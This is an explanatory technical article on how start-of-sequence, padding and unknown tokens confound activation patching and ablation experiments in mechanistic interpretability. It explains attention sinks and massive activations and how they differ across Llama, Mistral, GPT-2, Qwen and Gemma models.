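# Start-of-sequence, padding and unknown tokens as confounds in interpretability experiments

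## Which tokens and which experiments are at issue?

Start-of-sequence, padding and unknown tokens are entries in a language model's vocabulary that carry little or no text of their own. A start-of-sequence token marks where an input begins, a padding token extends a short input to the length of a longer one, and an unknown token stands in for characters that the vocabulary lacks. These tokens confound experiments in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers overwrite or delete one of a model's internal states and, if the output changes, conclude that the state mattered for the task. That conclusion is often wrong for these tokens, because the intervention can disturb the model generally without removing any information about the task.

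### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Before the model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Each model cuts text in its own way. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool that lets non-experts run interpretability experiments.

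The model maps each token to a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. The vector at one position and one layer is a *hidden state*. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so a hidden state is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers at that position. For this reason, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the hidden states at a position as a "residual stream". After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score, or *logit*, for each vocabulary entry, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

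Each layer has two parts. One is a feed-forward network, which works on every position separately and so cannot carry anything from one word to another. The other part, attention, does the carrying. It consists of several heads that run in parallel (eight per layer in the original transformer). For each position $i$ a head computes three vectors from the hidden state: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys at all permitted positions $j$, turns the results into weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

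$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key. Vaswani and colleagues write the same computation for all positions at once as $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results.

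The condition $j \le i$ is the *causal mask*. The model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives that position a weight of exactly zero. Models that generate text from left to right all have this mask. Position zero, the first place in the input, can therefore attend only to itself, so its hidden state at every layer depends only on the token there. If every input starts with the same special token, the hidden state at position zero is the same for every prompt.

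The division in the softmax matters just as much, because it forces a head's weights to sum to one. A head therefore cannot attend to nothing, and any weight that one position loses goes to the others. If a head gives 0.8 of its weight to position zero and 0.2 to the words of a sentence, removing position zero from the calculation multiplies each word's weight by five, even though the words have not changed. In general, removing a position with weight $a$ multiplies all the other weights by $1/(1-a)$. Many heads in trained models do concentrate their weight on position zero, which makes it an *attention sink*.

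A position thus affects a head in two ways. Its key helps determine how much attention weight it receives (the *score path*), and its value determines what it contributes with that weight (the *value path*). Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head attends to is completely separable from what it copies from them. So a position can receive most of a head's attention and contribute almost nothing through its value, yet still affect the output greatly by reducing the weight left for other positions.

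### The special tokens

Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, a page in the documentation for its Transformers library, lists the special tokens that a tokenizer may define. The *start-of-sequence token* (BOS) marks the beginning of an input, and the *end-of-sequence token* marks its end. The *padding token* makes the inputs in a batch equally long so that the hardware can process them together. An attention mask normally keeps the real tokens from attending to it. The *unknown token* stands for text outside the vocabulary. The *mask token* marks a hidden word and appears throughout the training of models such as BERT, which learn by predicting hidden words.

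*Filler tokens* are ordinary tokens, such as a row of dots, that a researcher places between a question and its answer. They carry no information about the question and have no vocabulary entry of their own. Filler, padding, unknown and mask tokens can all serve as *placeholder tokens*, which are used to hold a position rather than for their meaning.

Models differ in which of these tokens they have, and the differences can confound an experiment. Meta's Llama 3.1 has separate tokens for the start of the prompt, the end of the text and padding. Hugging Face's tokenizer code for GPT-2, a small OpenAI model still used in much interpretability research, defaults to a single end-of-text token for BOS, end-of-sequence and unknown. A researcher who replaces a word in GPT-2's input with "the unknown token" may therefore be inserting a signal that the document is over.

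Alibaba's Qwen models have no BOS, padding token or unknown token, as Qwen's *核心概念* ("Core Concepts") explains. They need no unknown token because their tokenizer builds its vocabulary from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and can therefore encode any text. Qwen's developers trained the models without padding by packing documents end to end, with an end-of-document token after each. People who need padding commonly reuse that token. Without a BOS, position zero holds the first token of the prompt, so "BOS" and "position zero" are not interchangeable.

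### Activation patching

Ablation and activation patching are the two standard ways to test whether an internal state matters. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, still call patching a central tool of the field. It copies an internal state from one run, the *donor*, into another run, the *recipient*. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with two prompts, a clean one, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted one, "The Colosseum is in". The experiment takes three runs:

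1. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, which leads to "Paris", and saves the internal states.
2. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, which leads to "Rome", and records the output.
3. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one state, for example the hidden state at the last token of the landmark's name in layer 10, with the saved state from the clean run.

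If the third run's output moves towards "Paris", the copied state was enough to carry the difference between the landmarks. The researcher then repeats the third run at other layers and positions to map where the effect is large.

To measure the movement, researchers often take the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the *logit difference*, and put it on a common scale:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

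A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. For example, if the logit difference were +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 after the patch, the score would be 6/8, or 0.75.

The score has a weakness that matters for tokens without content. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide based on their own practice, recommend the logit difference but warn that it can rise when a patch only damages the model. The corrupted run strongly favours "Rome", so a patch that evens out the model's predictions lowers "Rome" the most. In the example above, a patch that made the two cities equally likely would bring the logit difference to 0 and give a recovery of 0.5, even if it carried no information about the Eiffel Tower. They suggest checking the score of each answer separately to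 see whether "Paris" went up or "Rome" came down.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying clean states into a corrupted run (*denoising*) tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted states into a clean run (*noising*) tests whether the behaviour needs that state. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit that the two tests can give different results. If a component C works only when A and B are both intact, restoring A alone has no effect, but breaking A alone stops C. If C needs only one of them, restoring A alone makes C work, but breaking A alone has no effect.

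A patch also traces only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds the states that deal with the landmark, while using an Italian prompt about the Colosseum finds the states that deal with language. The tokens in the two prompts also have to line up. Zhang and Nanda swap key words only for related ones with the same number of tokens, since otherwise the fourth position may hold the end of a name in one prompt and a verb in the other. A researcher whose prompts differ in length can pad the shorter one, which is one way placeholder tokens enter an experiment, but then has to consider what the padding does.

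Even a well-made patch measures an effect with the rest of the model in one particular condition. Kadu and colleagues show that patching one component at a time generally cannot determine whether a head that adds 0.5 to the logit difference would still add 0.5 if an earlier head changed. When they changed both heads on one well-studied connection in GPT-2 small, the later head's effect shifted by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, so the usual assumption that the effect stays about the same held there. They treat the result as exploratory, and because it concerns a link between two heads, I would not extend it to a state that many heads read from at once.

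### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution and needs no matched pair of prompts. Since something has to stand in the component's place, the variants differ in what that is. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a component $c$ normally produces the activation $f^c(x)$ on input $x$, and the researcher puts $\tilde h$ in its place:

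| Ablation | Replacement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\tilde h = 0$ | a vector of zeros |
| Mean | $\tilde h = \mathbb{E}[f^c(\tilde x)]$ | the component's average over many other inputs |
| Resample | $\tilde h = f^c(\tilde x)$ | its value on one other input |

Resample ablation is another name for noising. Zero ablation is the simplest method and the hardest to justify because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, zero has no special meaning for an activation. It also doesn't reliably remove a position's influence. Leaving bias terms aside, a hidden state of zeros produces a key of zeros, so its attention score is 0. Since $\exp(0)$ is 1, the position still receives some of every head's attention weight, possibly a large share if the other scores are negative. Removing the position from attention entirely requires masking it, which is a different experiment.

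### Three things an intervention can change

A confound is a factor, other than the one under study, that could also have produced the result. When a researcher replaces the hidden state at one position, the replacement can affect the result in three ways. First, it can change the information stored there, which later positions would otherwise have copied through the value path. Second, it can change the key, and with it the attention weight that the position receives. Because weights sum to one, every later position then divides its attention differently over the whole input. Third, it can create an *out-of-distribution state*, one unlike those that occurred in training, and the later layers may respond to it in ways that reveal little about how they normally work. Only the first effect shows that the position held something the task needed, so the other two are confounds.

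Zhang and Nanda offer some evidence that the other two effects occur in practice. They gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Attention heads called name movers act at the last position and copy the name they attend to. On 500 clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which still makes a valid sentence, the heads kept their usual pattern with the two names exchanged. When they instead added random noise to the vector for the second "John", the attention split, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

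The split alone doesn't show whether the noise did more than remove information, because a model that had lost track of which name came twice could easily divide its attention the same way. In a follow-up test, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean activations of the earlier heads that largely determine where the name movers attend. This brought the recovery score to 1.04, a complete repair, after the name swap, but only to 0.49 after the noise. The noise had therefore done damage elsewhere that the missing information does not explain.

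The choice of corruption also changed conclusions about where a model stores facts. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of importance in the feed-forward layers around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with swapped names. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence for out-of-distribution behaviour tentative and do not dismiss the noise results as illusions, but they recommend swaps wherever the prompts allow them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, argues more bluntly that breaking a behaviour by pushing the model off its usual distribution is uninteresting for anyone looking for the circuit behind it.

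Tokens without content can confound an experiment in two ways. Position zero often draws a large share of the attention and has a hidden state unlike any other, while an unknown token in the middle of a sentence may never have appeared there in training. Some effects at contentless tokens may still be informative, because a dot or mask token that comes after a question can attend to the question, and its hidden state can come to hold part of the answer. This can't happen with a BOS token at position zero, because the causal mask keeps it from receiving anything from the text. Neither a token's lack of meaning nor a large effect on the output is enough to establish what its hidden state contains.

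## Why does the first token have unusual hidden states and draw so much attention?

Researchers discovered attention sinks while trying to limit the memory used in text generation. A model generating text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a *cache* to avoid recomputing them, and the cache grows with every token. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), Xiao, Tian and colleagues tried keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache, using Llama-2-13B and a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to choosing among five equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held the latest 1,024 tokens, but only 5.40 when it held the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020.

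The first four tokens of a book can hardly help a model predict its later chapters, and when Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four line breaks, perplexity rose only to 5.60. These positions mattered because many heads were sending most of their attention to the start of the text. When the keys of the first tokens leave the cache, their attention weight goes to the remaining tokens, and the heads' outputs change drastically.

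### The pattern in numbers

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured attention to position zero in GPT-2 small, using inputs of 40 tokens. Averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11 of 12, tokens in the second half of the input gave position zero 56% of their attention. An even split would have given it about 3%.

To compare models, researchers commonly use the *sink rate* that Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced. For each head $h$ in layer $l$, they average the weight that position $k$ receives from itself and from all later positions. They then count the heads whose average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. With positions numbered from zero:

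$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{i=k}^{T-1} a_{ik}^{l,h}, \qquad \text{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\left(\alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\right)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens, $L$ the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads per layer. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gu and colleagues use $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold, and they fix the length because the rate tends to fall as inputs grow longer. At 64 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.07 for position zero, so the threshold is roughly four times that score. The rate counts every head above the threshold equally, so a sink rate of 92% does not mean that position zero receives 92% of the attention.

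On ordinary text, Gu and colleagues found sink rates of 77% in GPT2-XL, 92% in Llama 2 7B, 97% in Mistral 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B. Sequences of random tokens still gave rates between 70% and 91%. Chat training changed the rate by less than one percentage point in the Llama models. Even Pythia-14M has sinks.

The hidden state at position zero also has a few coordinates that become enormous from an early layer onwards. Mingjie Sun and colleagues named these *massive activations* in 2024. Their criterion requires the largest coordinate to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the same criterion. In Google's Gemma 3 models, some values exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and become infinite when the model runs in that format.

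Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B the key and value vectors at position zero are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though the hidden state there is so large. The key still attracts attention because of its direction. A query's score with a key is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so for the same query, a key of length 2 at a cosine of 0.8 outscores a key of length 10 at a cosine of 0.1. In most sink heads, queries from all over the text point in roughly the same direction as the key at position zero.

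### From the causal mask to a massive activation

In Llama and similar models, the process starts with the causal mask, which lets position zero attend only to itself. Each head's output there is therefore the token's own value vector. At every later position, the output is a weighted average of several tokens' value vectors, and averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector.

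Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, work out the difference in a simplified model. They suppose that all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine $c$ with one shared direction, but are otherwise random. If a position gives weights $p_i$ to the tokens it can see, the expected squared length of the head's output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\text{output}\|^2 = c^2 + (1 - c^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

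At position zero the only weight is 1, so the length is 1. For a later position that divides its attention evenly over 64 tokens, the sum is 1/64, and with $c = 0.5$ the length drops to about 0.51. Peng and colleagues found the same trend in real models. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the first layer's attention output had an average length of 0.87 at position zero and 0.59 at position 64. The gap was smaller in Llama-3.2-1B, where the average length was 1.04 at position zero and 0.87 at position 64.

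These measurements alone do not show that the lack of blending causes the sink. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* by creating the same condition at a later token. They took 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens, left out the BOS token, and forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer. The sink rate at that token rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B. Massive activations also appeared there. The 16th token kept its embedding and its place in the text, so attending only to itself was enough to make it a sink. The effect was much weaker in Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the sink rate rose from 4% to 15%.

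Kiya and colleagues also ruled out the first token's position encoding as the cause of the attention sink. All five of their models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position and add nothing to the hidden state. When they gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position, the sink rate in Llama-2-7B fell only from 93.1% to 92.7%.

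Early layers then turn the small difference at position zero into a very large one. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov et al., 2025) reports that in Llama 2, the first attention layer maps first tokens and later tokens to separate regions, and a single neuron in the following feed-forward network distinguishes the two perfectly. A few neurons in a slightly later layer then add huge values to the first token's hidden state. When the researchers set those neurons' outputs to zero, the hidden state lost most of its excess size.

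The amplifying layer is early in the model, and its depth varies with model size and family. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found it at layer 2 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 4 of 80 in Llama-3-70B and layer 6 of 126 in Llama-3.1-405B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. Before the amplifying layer, the first token's activations are about as large as an ordinary token's, and the attention sinks begin in the next layer after it. Qwen3-4B has no BOS token, so a special embedding cannot be the source of the pattern.

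### How the amplifier works

The feed-forward network in these models computes

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The function SiLU returns nearly its input when that input is large and positive, and nearly zero when it is large and negative. For a strongly active neuron, the network therefore multiplies two quantities that both grow with the input. Doubling the input along the right direction roughly quadruples the output.

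Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, build their "spike" account on this property. In Llama 2 7B they treat SiLU as if it returned its input unchanged. Each output coordinate $k$ then becomes a quadratic function of the input, and for the few coordinates that carry massive activations one direction $s$ dominates that function:

$$\text{FFN}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

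All these coordinates have almost the same direction $s$, and each has a very large constant $\lambda_k$, so they spike together in nearly fixed proportions. The first attention layers move the hidden state of the token at position zero towards $s$. Most other tokens have almost no component along $s$, so their hidden states stay at an ordinary size.

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the quadratic growth but dispute the simplification that SiLU returns its input almost unchanged. They found this to be true in only one of the six models they examined, so the approximation from Llama 2 7B does not carry over to most other models. They trace the trigger for massive activations to a single input coordinate, which in Llama-3.2-1B is number 894 of 2,048. In an input of random tokens, this coordinate had a value of 8.8 for the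 first token and at most about 1 for the others. Mao and colleagues also fed the network random vectors and moved the largest value to different coordinates. Massive activations appeared when that value was at number 894 but not when it was at either of the two other coordinates they tried. The two accounts are similar in that a single coordinate is also a direction, but the newer results show that the trigger can be much narrower than a general pattern across the hidden state.

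The massive values persist through the middle layers because each layer only adds to the hidden state, and these layers' additions at the same coordinates are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the model, one or a few layers cancel the massive values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. Llama 2 7B acquires its massive activations in the second of its 32 layers and loses them in the 31st. Hidden states from the embedding layer or the last layer can therefore look ordinary at position zero, while those in between do not.

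Different first tokens end up with nearly the same key because the model divides the hidden state by its root mean square before each attention layer. Suppose a state has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. Its root mean square is about 15.7, so the large coordinate becomes 64 and the others shrink to 0.06. After this division, "The" and "Paris" have almost identical hidden states when either is the first token. Sun and colleagues found that the resulting keys occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's space. In sink heads, the queries lie closer to these keys than to those of ordinary tokens. This is not true of other heads, so a massive activation does not force every head to attend to position zero.

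### Sinks without massive activations

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together, but attention sinks don't require massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models of varying design, with 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. In the standard version, the largest activation reached 3,818 and the sink rate was 46%. Adding a normalisation step at the end of each block cut the largest activation to 520 but left the sink rate almost unchanged, at 45%. Replacing the normalisation with a function that limits each coordinate separately cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink rate to 61%.

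Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but the model may still have attention sinks. Researchers need to measure hidden-state norms and attention weights separately.

The softmax appears to be a deeper cause, because it makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to copy. Gu and colleagues trained small models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters. With ordinary attention, the sink rate was 18%. When they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each position independently and without that constraint, the rate fell to 0.4%. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the same change lowered the rate from 45% to 2.5%. In another experiment, they kept the softmax but gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was zero. The sink moved to this key in 73% of heads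 and disappeared from the first token.

### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 reaches the same result by another route. It adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so its first layer receives a direct signal that a token comes first. It also adds a learned bias $b_Q$ to every query. If $x_j$ is the input to the attention layer at position $j$, Ran-Milo and colleagues show that one part of the score is

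$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (W_K\, x_j)$$

where $W_K$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into keys. This term does not depend on which token is doing the attending, so a large value at position zero raises its score for the whole text. The value is large because the first feed-forward network transforms the first position vector into a state with a few massive coordinates, and in most layers $b_Q$ and $W_K$ give exactly those coordinates the most weight.

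Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part on 300 inputs of ordinary prose, mathematics and code:

| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to position zero | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the BOS token's embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Remove the query biases | 0.251 | 44.7% |
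| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Zero the key weights at the three massive coordinates | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights at three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100% |

In the second and third rows, the sink remains without any token embedding at position zero but disappears without the right position vector, so it depends on the position vector rather than the token. Gu and colleagues had seen the same dependence in the larger GPT2-XL when they swapped the first and fifth position vectors in inputs that repeated a single token. The sink rate at the first token fell from 62% to 1%, and the rate at the fifth became 58%.

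The causal mask alone evidently does little in GPT-2. Without the position vectors, the first token still attends only to itself, but position zero gets less than a fifth of its usual attention. In Llama, which has no such vectors, the first token's attention only to itself is the main signal. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that no component of the GPT-2 circuit is necessary in general, since other researchers have found sinks in models without query biases, without feed-forward networks and without any position encoding. Disabling a component that removes the sink in one model may therefore not remove it in another.

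### Position or the BOS token?

Many models were trained with a BOS token always at position zero, so either the token or its position could cause the sink. Peng and colleagues removed the token from four models that normally use it and calculated the sink rate both over all layers and excluding the first two.

| Model | All layers, with BOS | All layers, without BOS | Third layer on, with BOS | Third layer on, without BOS |
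|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.69% | 89.40% | 95.39% | 95.35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.32% | 79.49% | 91.53% | 90.85% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.14% | 89.78% | 96.71% | 96.69% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.45% | 1.87% | 87.91% | 1.92% |

In the Llama models, BOS matters to the attention sink only in the first two layers. After that, whichever token is at position zero takes on the sink role almost completely. In Mistral, however, the sink at position zero depends on BOS.

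Kiya and colleagues instead swapped BOS with the 16th token of each passage. In Llama-2-7B, the sink rate at position zero hardly changed, from 93% to 92%, but the relocated BOS also became a sink in 76% of heads. (A head can count toward both rates because it may give more than 0.3 of its attention weight to each of two positions.) In Llama-3.2-3B, the rates after the swap were 89% at position zero and 43% at the relocated BOS. In Mistral, the rate at position zero fell from 98% to 17%, and the relocated BOS reached 64%. Position zero and BOS can therefore each trigger a sink independently in the Llama models, while in Mistral the trigger is mostly BOS.

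The result for Llama 2 conflicts with an earlier one from Oh and colleagues, who list Llama 2 as a model that responds to the starting position and not to BOS. Kiya and colleagues averaged over 100 passages and used a defined measure, so their figure is safer to rely on. Researchers whose Llama 2 prompts have a BOS token in the middle should treat it as a likely sink.

In the broadest test of the role of position, Sun and colleagues placed every entry of a model's vocabulary at position zero in turn and checked for massive activations. These developed for 31,887 of 32,000 entries (99.65%) in Llama 2 7B and for 98.4% in Qwen2.5 7B. The few exceptions were mainly rare characters from languages with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed since training began. Tokens that developed massive activations at position zero rarely did so later in a text. The test did not measure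 attention, but it makes it very unlikely that any particular word could give position zero an ordinary hidden state in these models.

Google's Gemma models don't fit either pattern neatly. Owen and colleagues ran each model with and without BOS and found that the token matters considerably in Gemma, but how much varies with the model's generation and size. Results from one Gemma model therefore don't reliably carry over to another.

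It is unclear why Mistral differs so much. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a limited stretch of recent text. In a long document, BOS soon falls outside this window, so they argue that the model never develops a sink based on position. They did not test this by training models with and without the window, and there is some evidence against it. When Gu and colleagues trained small models with sliding windows and tested them on text without BOS, a sink still formed on the first token unless the window was small.

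Training can also make a token at another position the sink. When Gu and colleagues put the same fixed token in second position in every training sequence, the sink rate was 69% there and zero at the first position. A token that is always present and carries no information can evidently draw the sink away from the first position. In most models BOS is both such a token and the first in the sequence, which may be why sinks form faster with it. Peng and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters, one with BOS and one without. After 20 billion tokens, the sink rate was 36% with BOS and 10% without, but after 100 billion the rates were 77% and 80%.

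### Full stops, line breaks and repeated tokens

Sinks can also form later in a text, most often on punctuation and line breaks. Sun and colleagues trace some of these to the early layers, where the tokens' vectors are unusually long after normalisation. This leads several heads to attend from each such token mainly to itself. The token then receives little from its neighbours and goes through nearly the same steps as a first token, including the amplification. Kiya and colleagues leave open whether their explanation covers sinks that arise naturally mid-text.

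In Mistral 7B, the position of a sink can depend on BOS. In an example that Oh and colleagues examined, the first full stop had the massive activation when the input had no BOS. When they put BOS at the start, BOS had the massive activation and the full stop no longer did. When they inserted BOS after the full stop, both had massive activations. A plausible reason is the causal mask, which lets the full stop attend to a BOS token before it but not to one after it.

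Repeating a token can also produce sinks. In a sequence that consists of one repeated token, every position averages identical value vectors, so the result equals any one of them and each position looks like position zero. Gu and colleagues prove that, in models with rotary embeddings, all these positions have identical hidden states at every layer. They all develop massive activations and share the attention among them, so the sink rate at position zero falls to 0% in Llama and Mistral even though every position acts as a sink. GPT-2's position vectors still distinguish the first copy, so GPT2-XL keeps a rate of 62%.

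A single different token can interrupt the effect. When Kiya and colleagues inserted one at the third position in Llama-3.2-3B, the massive activations remained on the first two tokens and faded after that. But a long enough repetition can bring them back. Yona and colleagues prove that, as a token repeats after a fixed opening, the hidden state of its last copy approaches the state the token would have alone at position zero, because the opening makes up an ever smaller share of what each copy attends to. If attention were even, an opening of five tokens would receive only 1% of the weight after 500 copies. In Llama 2, Yona and colleagues found that repeated copies of "the" drew about as much attention as a normal first token, and that the same few neurons amplified both. An experiment that inserts a long row of identical dots or padding tokens, and leaves them visible to attention, may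 therefore create new sinks.

### What to watch for in each model

In Llama models, the sink moves to the first word of the prompt when BOS is left out, with noticeable differences only in the first two layers. Prompts should still follow the training format because BOS improves predictions. Peng and colleagues found that leaving it out raised Llama-3.1-8B's average loss per token from 2.66 to 2.79. Researchers should also check that their software has not added a second BOS. One extra copy raises the loss only slightly, from 2.66 to 2.68, but eight copies raise it to 2.93. A BOS left in the middle when two prompts are joined is more troublesome because it can become a second sink.

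In patching experiments on Mistral, the donor and recipient prompts need to either both include BOS or both omit it. If only one has it, the patch compares a run whose sink is at position zero with a run whose sink may be on a later full stop. Omitting BOS from both makes position zero much less of a problem, and in Peng and colleagues' test it slightly lowered the loss, from 2.44 to 2.39. But the first full stop then needs the same care as position zero in other models, and its position varies from prompt to prompt.

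GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen often run without a BOS token, so the first word of the prompt becomes the attention sink. This is a problem when the word under study comes first, as in "Paris is the capital of". Its hidden state in the middle layers then mainly reflects its position, and patching it also replaces the sink. Starting both prompts in a patching experiment with the same few neutral words moves the word out of position zero. In GPT-2, anything that shifts or replaces position vectors can move the sink, so prompts that differ in length need particular care.

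Each Gemma model needs its own check with and without BOS, and so does each model with a newer attention design, which may have hardly any sink. In Peng and colleagues' comparison of models with about 1 billion parameters, adding a learned gate to the output of attention cut the sink rate from 54% to 0.5%.

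## Does an attention sink carry information about the text?

Because of the causal mask, an attention sink at position zero cannot hold any information about the text after it. Every later token can attend to the first one, but *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention never updates the first token with information from later tokens.

How much attention the sink receives, however, does depend on the text. For a head at position $i$, let $a_{i0}$ be the weight on position zero, and let $\bar v_i$ be the weighted average of the values at all other positions, with their weights scaled up to sum to one. The head's output is then

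$$\text{output}_i = a_{i0}\,v_0 + (1 - a_{i0})\,\bar v_i$$

With a BOS token, $v_0$ is the same for every prompt, but $a_{i0}$ varies with the token at position $i$ and its context. A head can therefore use a sink with constant content to control how much a token takes from the rest of the text. Two of the main explanations of sinks rely on this control. One is that sinks let a head do nothing, and the other is that they limit the mixing of information between tokens. The third main explanation is that some sinks collect information and broadcast it, which requires a sink that can attend to the text.

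### Letting a head do nothing

If $v_0$ is close to zero, the first term of the formula is negligible and the head's output is about $(1 - a_{i0})\,\bar v_i$. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the factor $1 - a_{i0}$ as an implicit gate on the head. A head that puts 95% of its attention weight on such a sink adds only about 5% of what it would add with no weight on the sink.

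A sink that serves this purpose has to have a small value vector, as Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove. Suppose a head gives a sink $s$ at least $1 - \epsilon$ of its weight, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon}$$

For example, with $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V_{\max} = 1$, the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.16, because the other values have too little weight to cancel a longer one. This explanation therefore predicts the short value vectors that Gu and colleagues found at position zero in Llama 3 8B.

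*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) showed how such a head arises in a model with one layer and one head. They trained the model on strings of characters that start with a BOS token. After most characters, the next one is drawn at random, with probabilities based on the character pairs in Shakespeare. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger. The trained head attended to the preceding character at the triggers and mostly to BOS everywhere else, and BOS had the shortest value vector. When they removed the head's output, the model copied worse than random guessing but predicted the other characters no worse than before. They call the head *active* at the triggers and *dormant* elsewhere.

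Llama 2 7B shows the same behaviour. Head 25 in layer 16 is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles, where it attends mainly to the sink. Setting the head's output to zero raised the model's loss considerably on code and hardly at all on Wikipedia. The attention pattern alone would not show that the head contributes little on Wikipedia.

A head can also change its behavior from one token to the next. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS the shortest, so the head changes the current token's representation a lot after an apostrophe and hardly at all elsewhere.

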